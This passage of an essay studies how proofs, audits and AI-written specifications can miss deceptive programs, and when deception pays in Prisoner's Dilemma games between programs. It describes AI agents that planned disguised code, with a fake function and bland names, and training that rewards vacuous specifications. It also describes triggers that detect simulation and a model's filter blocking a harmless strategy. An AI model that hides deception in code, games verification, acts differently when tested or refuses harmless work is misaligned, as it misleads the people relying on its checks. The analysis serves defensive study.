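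- It included only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this one never went down, which is false for devices that follow the standard.
- Each party went through its steps in a straight line, without the resent messages that cause a reset.

The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, so anyone who wanted a manageable proof had to leave things out. A dishonest author could make the same kind of omission to deceive readers, who would have trouble telling it from an honest one.

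In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that defeated the first official fix too. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes the counters, the resent messages and a power-saving mode that the later variants exploit. The attacks appear in the model when no fixes are applied. After adding two of the fixes that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed, chiefly a rule against resetting the counter of a key already in use, they proved that the keys stay secret.

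Even this proof covers only the protocol's design. No proof about the standard could have revealed Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep transmitting data after a device had disconnected.

### The property that nobody had proved

Balancer is an exchange on several blockchains where users pool tokens for trading and receive shares in the pool. Certora, a company that verifies smart contracts, reviewed some of Balancer's pools in 2022 and proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that a pool can't issue new shares unless its assets increase.

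On 3 November 2025, an attacker emptied many of these pools. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) put the loss at $128.64 million in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*. Rekt's *Balancer* traces about $111 million to the main attacker and suggests that the higher figure may include thefts by copycats.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces the flaw to rounding. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the pool multiplied the amount by a conversion rate, rounded the result down, and used the rounded figure to calculate what the trader owed. A comment in the code described the expected impact of the rounding as "minimal". Suppose the rate is 1.1 and the trader asks for 9,000,003 of the token's smallest units. The exact result is 9,900,003.3, so rounding costs the pool only 0.3 of a unit. But if the trader asks for 9 units,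 the pool charges for 9 instead of 9.9, a discount of about 9%. The attacker drained the pool until such tiny amounts mattered, then made more than 65 small trades in a row.

Neither of the proved statements restricts the price of a trade. Certora lists two more that would have caught the flaw:

- Swapping one token for another and back again never yields more than the trader started with.
- No user's action lowers the value of a share.

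A depositor could have asked for either without knowing anything about rounding. But the right statement alone might not have been enough. Certora adds that simplifying the pool's arithmetic for the proofs made them easier but can hide small rounding errors.

Audits also left gaps. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the code the company first reviewed, in April 2021, did not yet contain the flaw, though the auditors found similar rounding problems. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write that their company, OpenZeppelin, had audited only versions that predate the flaw. Readers told that a program is "verified" or "audited" should therefore ask which statements the proof covers and which version the auditors read.

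### When an AI model writes the specification

The neighbour may want an AI model to write the specification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They ran each specification against the site's official tests and against inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the May study, wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models' specifications passed for 51.1 to 57.8%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. When another AI model judged the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

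Most faulty specifications have subtler flaws than vacuity. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written specifications whose programs had passed verification. It used three checks, which looked for vacuity, tested concrete cases and compared each specification with a reference. Only 104 specifications were flagged as vacuous, but just 42.3% of the total passed all three checks. In one example, a program should return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the program could return [9].

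The 42.3% figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. More than half of the flagged specifications failed only because the verifier could not prove that they matched the reference, which doesn't show that they differ. If we count only those with a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity, about 24% of the 7,081 were faulty. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) also argues that requiring proofs of equivalence underrates the models, and recommends judging them by test cases. The *VerusEval* experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and current ones may do better.

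A specification that copies a mistake from the program is more worrying for the neighbour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models, including GPT-5.5, written requirements and programs that did not meet them, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail for such a program. Only about a quarter of the 903 programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the wrong program passed verification. The specification had copied the program's mistake in 111 of these cases and was too weak to expose it in the other 74. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

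The repaired statement about the deposit contains a mistake of the same kind. Its `b` copies the test in the code and counts only reports that arrive *before day 30*, so it misses the known problem with late reports. If the statement also covered breaches that the monitor reports a few days later, the original ten lines would rightly fail.

Training that rewards a model for passing verification can teach it to rely on weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training task whose specification required only that the result be at least 0, so a program that always returned the same number could pass. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for vacuous specifications, since a model might otherwise learn to prefer them to meaningful ones that are harder to prove.

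### How to test a specification

Readers' best protection against an author who leaves things out of the specification is to write it themselves. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or the tools have a matching one. Honest developers seldom make both mistakes together, but a dishonest author who writes both the code and the specification can match them deliberately. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a check against this in AI training, which extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original to expose any clause the model added, dropped or changed.

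If the neighbour uses an AI model to write the specification, the model should see the promise and the format of the messages, but not the firm's code. However, in the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, only 9% of the specifications written for correct programs without the code passed verification, compared with 23% of those written from the code alone. The models had trouble guessing details such as loop invariants, which depend on how the program works. The neighbour can safely leave those details to the firm, as in proof-carrying code.

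The neighbour can then test the specification on programs that ought to fail. Here are five bad versions of the deposit and the three statements discussed so far:

| Program | if `active` and `b`, then `r` = 100 | if `b`, then `a` = 0 | Parts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author can deactivate it | passes | fails | fails |
| It ignores every message | fails | passes | fails |
| It discards messages on day 17 | fails | fails | fails |
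| It pays the reader without any breach | passes | passes | passes |
| It refunds the author after a late report | passes | passes | passes |

The last two rows show that the firm still needs another line, "if `r` = 100, then `b`", to protect it from an undeserved payment, and that the neighbour still needs the correction about late reports.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automatically disables random parts of a program and checks whether the result still passes verification. For three functions in IronFleet, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts respectively to disable duplicate handling without breaking the proof. But a tool that only removes or changes code would never have produced the deactivation function, so the neighbour should also ask someone to write the most profitable cheating program they can think of and check whether the specification rules it out.

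Testing a specification against concrete cases takes less work. *VerusEval* took specifications that matched their references, altered them, and checked whether a set of example inputs and outputs revealed the change. The examples exposed 391 of 394 narrowed preconditions and 334 of 415 loosened postconditions, the two changes a dishonest author would want. These were simple changes to a single clause, though, and *VerusEval* already had a trusted reference from which to build the examples.

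A proof can also succeed without testing anything. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found bugs in the specifications of code that had already passed verification, including final checks that no run of the program could reach. Some of these bugs had survived for years. A reader can test for this problem by replacing the final check with one that is plainly false. If the proof still succeeds, then proving the original check established nothing.

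### Forbidding everything else

The neighbour can write a complete model of the program and require the code to do nothing else, so that they don't have to list every forbidden act. The 12-cell table from the section on simple code is such a model. A message from the author on day 10 belongs in the cell for "any other message, before day 30", which reads "no change", so the deactivation function fails the check even if the neighbour did not foresee it.

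A complete model deals with missing "only if" clauses, unmentioned changes, and conditions that the author controls. Each cell of its table also states what the program must do, so the model rules out a program that ignores every message. It can't guarantee that the inputs are true. It also covers only the messages and powers it includes, so if an administrator can replace the code, the table has to include that power.

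This method can't catch a rule that is missing from the top-level specification. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues proved that their code follows a simpler model of the system, but their top-level specification left out the rule about duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap by combining that specification with a simple counter and proving that the specification allowed a single request to add 1 to leave the counter at any value. The neighbour could check the deposit table in the same way, by proving that no sequence of messages before day 30 pays the author.

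The model also has to describe the program that runs. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports on a cloud platform whose developers compared records of the running software with their formal model. Some violations they had found existed only in the model, and the software had bugs that checking the model alone could not reveal.

### Does this only move the deceit?

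A dishonest author could now write an underhanded specification instead of underhanded code. The firm's `active` is an example, since it looks like a harmless detail. A specification can also hide a weak promise in its definitions, for example by defining "reported breach" to exclude reports on day 17. Omissions are in one respect harder to find than bad code, because the reviewer has to notice that a line is missing.

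One reply is that a specification is usually shorter than the code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* gives a median of 16 lines per specification in one collection of problems and 117 in another, and the reader can ignore the proofs. This advantage disappears for very small programs. A full specification of the deposit is about as long as its ten lines of code, so the neighbour might do just as well to check the code directly. For a compiler or a trading pool, the specification can be much shorter than the code, though the count should include the definitions it depends on.

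Specifications can also be reused, with the same benefits as a standard code template. They are more flexible than a template because thousands of deposits can share one specification even if every author writes different code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) has AI agents write both programs and proofs but protects the specifications from the agents. It concludes that people should now focus their attention on the specifications.

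Reusing a specification only helps if someone checks it. *VerusEval* took its 762 reference specifications from existing collections. The researchers reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. They repaired one by restoring a missing guarantee, and 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the corrected version.

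## When does a deceptive program pay?

Every check described so far misses some decoys, and the strictest ones also reject honest programs. An imperfect check can still be enough if it makes deception unprofitable. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma determine how good the check has to be.

### A small model

Suppose an author publishes either an honest program, which cooperates if the reader cooperates and defects otherwise, or a decoy, which always defects.

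| | Reader cooperates | Reader defects |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program | author 3, reader 3 | author 1, reader 1 |
| Decoy | author 5, reader 0 | author 1, reader 1 |

If the reader thinks the program is honest with probability h, cooperating earns the reader 3h on average and defecting earns 1. The reader should therefore cooperate only if h is at least 1/3.

Suppose the reader runs a check and cooperates only with programs that pass. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that a decoy passes, and assume for now that honest programs always pass. An honest author earns 3. A decoy's author earns 5 with probability m and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4m, which exceeds 3 only if m is above 1/2. A check that catches slightly more than half of all decoys therefore makes honesty the better choice.

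The threshold is lower if the check also rejects honest programs. If it rejects a share f of them, an honest author earns 3 − 2f on average, and a decoy earns more than that whenever m exceeds (1 − f)/2. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the repaired files and missed about 4% of the flawed ones. If it missed decoys at the same rate as flawed files, a reader who refused every flagged program would narrowly deter them, because 4% is below the resulting threshold of 6%. But an honest author would earn 1.24 on average, hardly more than the 1 that both sides get without any program.

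A penalty raises the threshold. If the author of a decoy loses 4 whenever the check catches it, the average falls to 8m − 3, and the decoy does better than an honest program only if m exceeds 3/4. But the reader must tell deceit from an honest program rejected by mistake, and underhanded code gives its author an excuse. If every rejected author incurs the penalty, a false-rejection rate of 1/3 lowers the threshold back to 1/2.

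| Rule | Honest author earns | Decoy's author earns | A decoy pays if m exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest programs always pass | 3 | 1 + 4m | 1/2 |
| The check rejects a share f of honest programs | 3 − 2f | 1 + 4m | (1 − f)/2 |
| The author of a caught decoy pays 4 | 3 | 8m − 3 | 3/4 |
| Every rejected author pays 4 | 3 − 6f | 8m − 3 | 3(1 − f)/4 |

### What a pass is worth to the reader

How a reader should respond to the current program is a separate question from how to deter future decoys. Suppose 20% of authors are honest, m is 1/2 and honest programs always pass. Of 100 programs, all 20 honest ones pass and so do 40 of the 80 decoys. A program that passes is honest with probability 20/60, or 1/3, and the reader does equally well by cooperating or defecting. If the check also rejected one honest program in five, the probability would fall to 16/56, or about 29%, and the reader would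 do better by defecting even when a program passes.

A check that deters nearly all decoys can also undermine itself, because readers will be tempted to skip it to save effort. Suppose m is 0.2, but the reader checks only some programs and accepts the rest unread. If the reader checks fewer than 62.5% of programs, a decoy gets through more than half the time, and so pays. Skipping the check is a particular danger when many people rely on the same code, because each can hope that somebody else has read it.

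### Authors pick the best disguise

The m in these formulas is the pass rate of the best decoy the author can find, which may be far above the average for a collection of decoys. For example, if a check always catches nine of ten kinds of disguise and always misses the tenth, its average miss rate across the ten kinds is 10%, well below 1/2. But an author who knows about the tenth kind can get past the check every time.

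In the attacks by Alexopoulos and colleagues, rehearsal raised the number of flawed changes that passed from 4 in 33 to 32 in 33. If we treat these as miss rates, the first is far below the threshold and the second far above it.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a decoy's author can return under a new name and each try is independent, a decoy with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four tries.

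Readers can lower the miss rate m by keeping secret which check they will run. If there are three checks and each misses a different disguise, a reader who runs one at random has a miss rate of at most 1/3, because the author must choose a disguise without knowing which check the reader will run. Running all three would be better still, if the reader has the resources.

### Readers who demand proof

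In the model, DupocBot has a miss rate of zero if its proof system is sound, but a high f, because it also refuses honest programs that it can't analyse.

This strictness is more worthwhile when fewer authors are honest. A more lenient reader might use a check that passes every honest program but misses half of the decoys. If 80% of authors are honest, the strict reader does better than the lenient one only if fewer than 1 in 16 honest programs lack a proof. If 20% are honest, the strict reader does better even if most honest programs lack one. These figures assume a fixed mix of authors, but Critch and colleagues expect programs like DupocBot to change the mix, because authors who want these programs to cooperate have to write code that is easy to verify. They leave open when a whole population would move toward writing such code.

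For programs that nobody can prove anything about, such as large neural networks, Cooper and colleagues build on a design that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019:

```
with probability e: cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against me and see what it does
    cooperate if it cooperated, defect if it defected
```

When two copies meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Eventually one of these simulations takes the first line and cooperates, and every program above it copies that answer, so both players get 3. Against a program that always defects, a copy cooperates only with probability e, so the defector's author earns 1 + 4e. This is the decoy formula with a miss rate that the reader can choose. A smaller e gives more protection but takes more computing. An e of 1% requires 99 nested simulations on average.

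A hidden trigger could defeat this design if it could detect a simulation, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid this problem when they simulate one another, because a simulated program receives the same kinds of input as a real one and so can't distinguish the two cases. A program that can read a clock or look up an account balance might be able to.

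### Readers who see only part of the program

The small model reduces everything that a reader learns to a pass or a fail. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues analysed a richer one, in which each program receives partial information about its opponent. It works as follows:

1. Both players choose from a library of eight programs, which includes DupocBot, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects.
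2. Instead of the opponent's text, each program receives a list of eight probabilities, one for each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule produces the list from the opponent's actual program and gives higher probabilities to programs that resemble it.
3. The program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution.

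The researchers tried two definitions of similarity, one based on whether programs take the same actions against the same opponents and the other on whether their code has a similar structure. They also varied how much the probabilities reveal about the opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). For each setting, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

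Full cooperation appeared abruptly. With a caution of 0.8 and lists based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity of behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
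| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The outcomes of some pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. The researchers repeated the analysis under the other possible answer and again found full cooperation at high transparency, but no single threshold.

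Their payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, a reader still needs a probability of 1/3 that the program is honest, but a decoy does better than an honest program only if its miss rate exceeds 2/3.

The finding that more transparency sustains more cooperation depends on who controls the information. In this model, a designer fixes the rule that produces the probabilities, and a player can change what the opponent learns only by submitting a different program from the library. Someone who writes a decoy wants it to send one program's signal but behave like another, and none of the eight programs was written to do this. Publishing more source code may not increase transparency in this sense if the code was written to mislead. Duclaux and colleagues also point out that DupocBot loses its guarantee when it receives probabilities, because it may face an opponent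 about which it has proved nothing.

### When AI models write and read the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well AI models understand programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They took 239 strategies, averaging 76 lines each, from an open-source library. For each one, a model had to predict from the code whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then repeated the test with the comments and class names removed, and again with every name replaced by a random string.

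| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |

The models evidently followed the logic of the code and did not rely only on the names in it. They had more trouble predicting strategies that use random numbers. These models are from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

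But the results provide little evidence about decoys. Scrambled names make a program harder to read, but it still does what its instructions appear to do, and the programs in the library weren't written to fool anyone. An underhanded program usually has sensible names and a line whose effect differs from what the reader expects. The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error, accepting a decoy and rejecting an honest program, so they can't serve as a miss rate. And the test covered only the next ten rounds, so a strategy triggered to defect in round 11 would count as cooperative.

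In a second experiment, the AI model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a small grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each match had ten stages, and before each stage the agents could read their opponent's previous program and write a new one. A program could also read the opponent's current code while running.

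The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to mislead its opponent wherever that helped. They reminded the deceptive agents that the opponent would see their code, and suggested using the program's logic or presentation to mislead it.

GPT-4o then classified the programs, given each agent's code and written plan. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead. But they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Agents of every type generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

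One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent in the Coin Game always moved predictably, so it planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it also planned to include a fake function that looked like a simple rule, a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule, and bland names for the parts that did the simulation. The finished program contains neither the fake function nor the comment. The instructions for the coding step had asked for code without comments, and the loop that simulates the opponent is in plain view. This example is therefore a poor test of how well AI models can write underhanded code.

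Deception may also have earned so little because the game was repeated. The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the record of earlier moves. An opponent that responds to a program's past moves can't lose for long to misleading source code.

To see which goals would survive in the long run, the researchers simulated populations in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both of the other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were each stable, so cooperation can survive among such agents but doesn't necessarily displace deception that is already common.

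A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows how easily a reader can adopt a weak check. They asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. They suggested counting how often the words for cooperation and defection appear in the opponent's code, or assuming that very short code may be cooperative. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. But both sides had received the same friendly instructions, and someone could quickly write a decoy that passes either check.

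### Later experiments

No later experiment has tested disguised programs in such a game, but two from August 2026 come close. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the strategies are short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can share them equally or take them all. An AI model reads both players' documents and makes the choice. Every strategy plays both roles. Strategies that shared with cooperative players and took from selfish ones did best. Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points.

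A decoy is almost impossible in this game, because the model carries out the same text that the other side reads. But we can use the scoring rules to calculate what one would earn. Suppose a program that read exactly like Mirror, but always took everything, replaced Mirror in the tournament. It would score 61.0 if all seven strategies that shared with Mirror still shared with it, and 57.6 if one of them refused. To do better than Mirror, it would have to fool about 92% of them on average. This threshold is much higher than the 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the dictator gives up little by sharing, while receiving a share is worth about five times as much. In general, a program is unlikely to gain from deception when honesty requires it to give up little and distrust would make it lose a lot.

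By the same arithmetic, honest authors lose a lot when a judge misreads their programs. When the researcher repeated the tournament with Claude Fable 5 as the judge, the model's security filter blocked eight rounds involving one harmless strategy.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told AI agents how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100%. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Some cooperated even when told a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were pure noise. No opponent in the experiment forged a score, but these results suggest that a forged score would work on some models.

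### Making deception unprofitable without reading

A reader who doubts the check can use a deposit to change the payoffs. In the small model, suppose the author locks up an amount B that goes to the reader if the program defects against a cooperating reader. A decoy that passes the check then earns its author 5 − B. If B is 2, that is no more than an honest author gets, so the author gains nothing from using a decoy, even if the check never catches one. The reader is also protected, getting 2 from the deposit by cooperating with a decoy, compared with 1 for defecting. If the reader can prove a breach only half the time, the deposit has to be 4.

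The plant owner's ten-line program is a deposit of this kind. The neighbour still has to read code, but only the ten lines that hold the money, however complicated the rest of the arrangement is. The drawback is that an honest firm has to tie up its money and risks losing it through an accidental bug.

Starting with a small deal limits what the reader can lose to a decoy that always defects, but not to one whose trigger depends on the amount. Suppose the parties first make a deal at a tenth of the full size, and the reader refuses to continue after a breach. A decoy that always defects earns its author 0.5 from the small deal and 1 from the large one, a total of 1.5, compared with 3.3 for an honest program. A decoy with the trigger could cooperate in the small deal and defect in the large one, for a total of 5.3.

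A series of deals guards against this if no single deal is too large. An author who cheats in one deal gains twice its size but loses twice the size of every later deal the reader would have accepted. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the current deal is larger than the expected total of all later ones. If all deals are the same size, an even chance of another deal after each one is enough to remove the gain. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, notes that the players must not know when the series will end, since nothing deters cheating in a final deal. It also tests reputation, where players change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before. Reputation does little to deter an author who can start again under a new name.

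Liability works like a deposit that the author pays only after losing in court. In the model, it deters a decoy if the amount owed, multiplied by the chance of collecting it, is at least 2. The reader therefore needs to know who the author is and whether they could pay. The written terms should make the author responsible for the outcome, whatever its cause, because the reader may never manage to prove that a misleading line was deliberate.

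Readers can also learn from how an author responds to such terms. If an honest program has a 1% chance of a serious bug, liability of 2 costs its author 0.02 on average, while the author of a decoy expects to pay nearly the full 2. If an author could afford the terms but refuses them, the reader has a reason to lower h.
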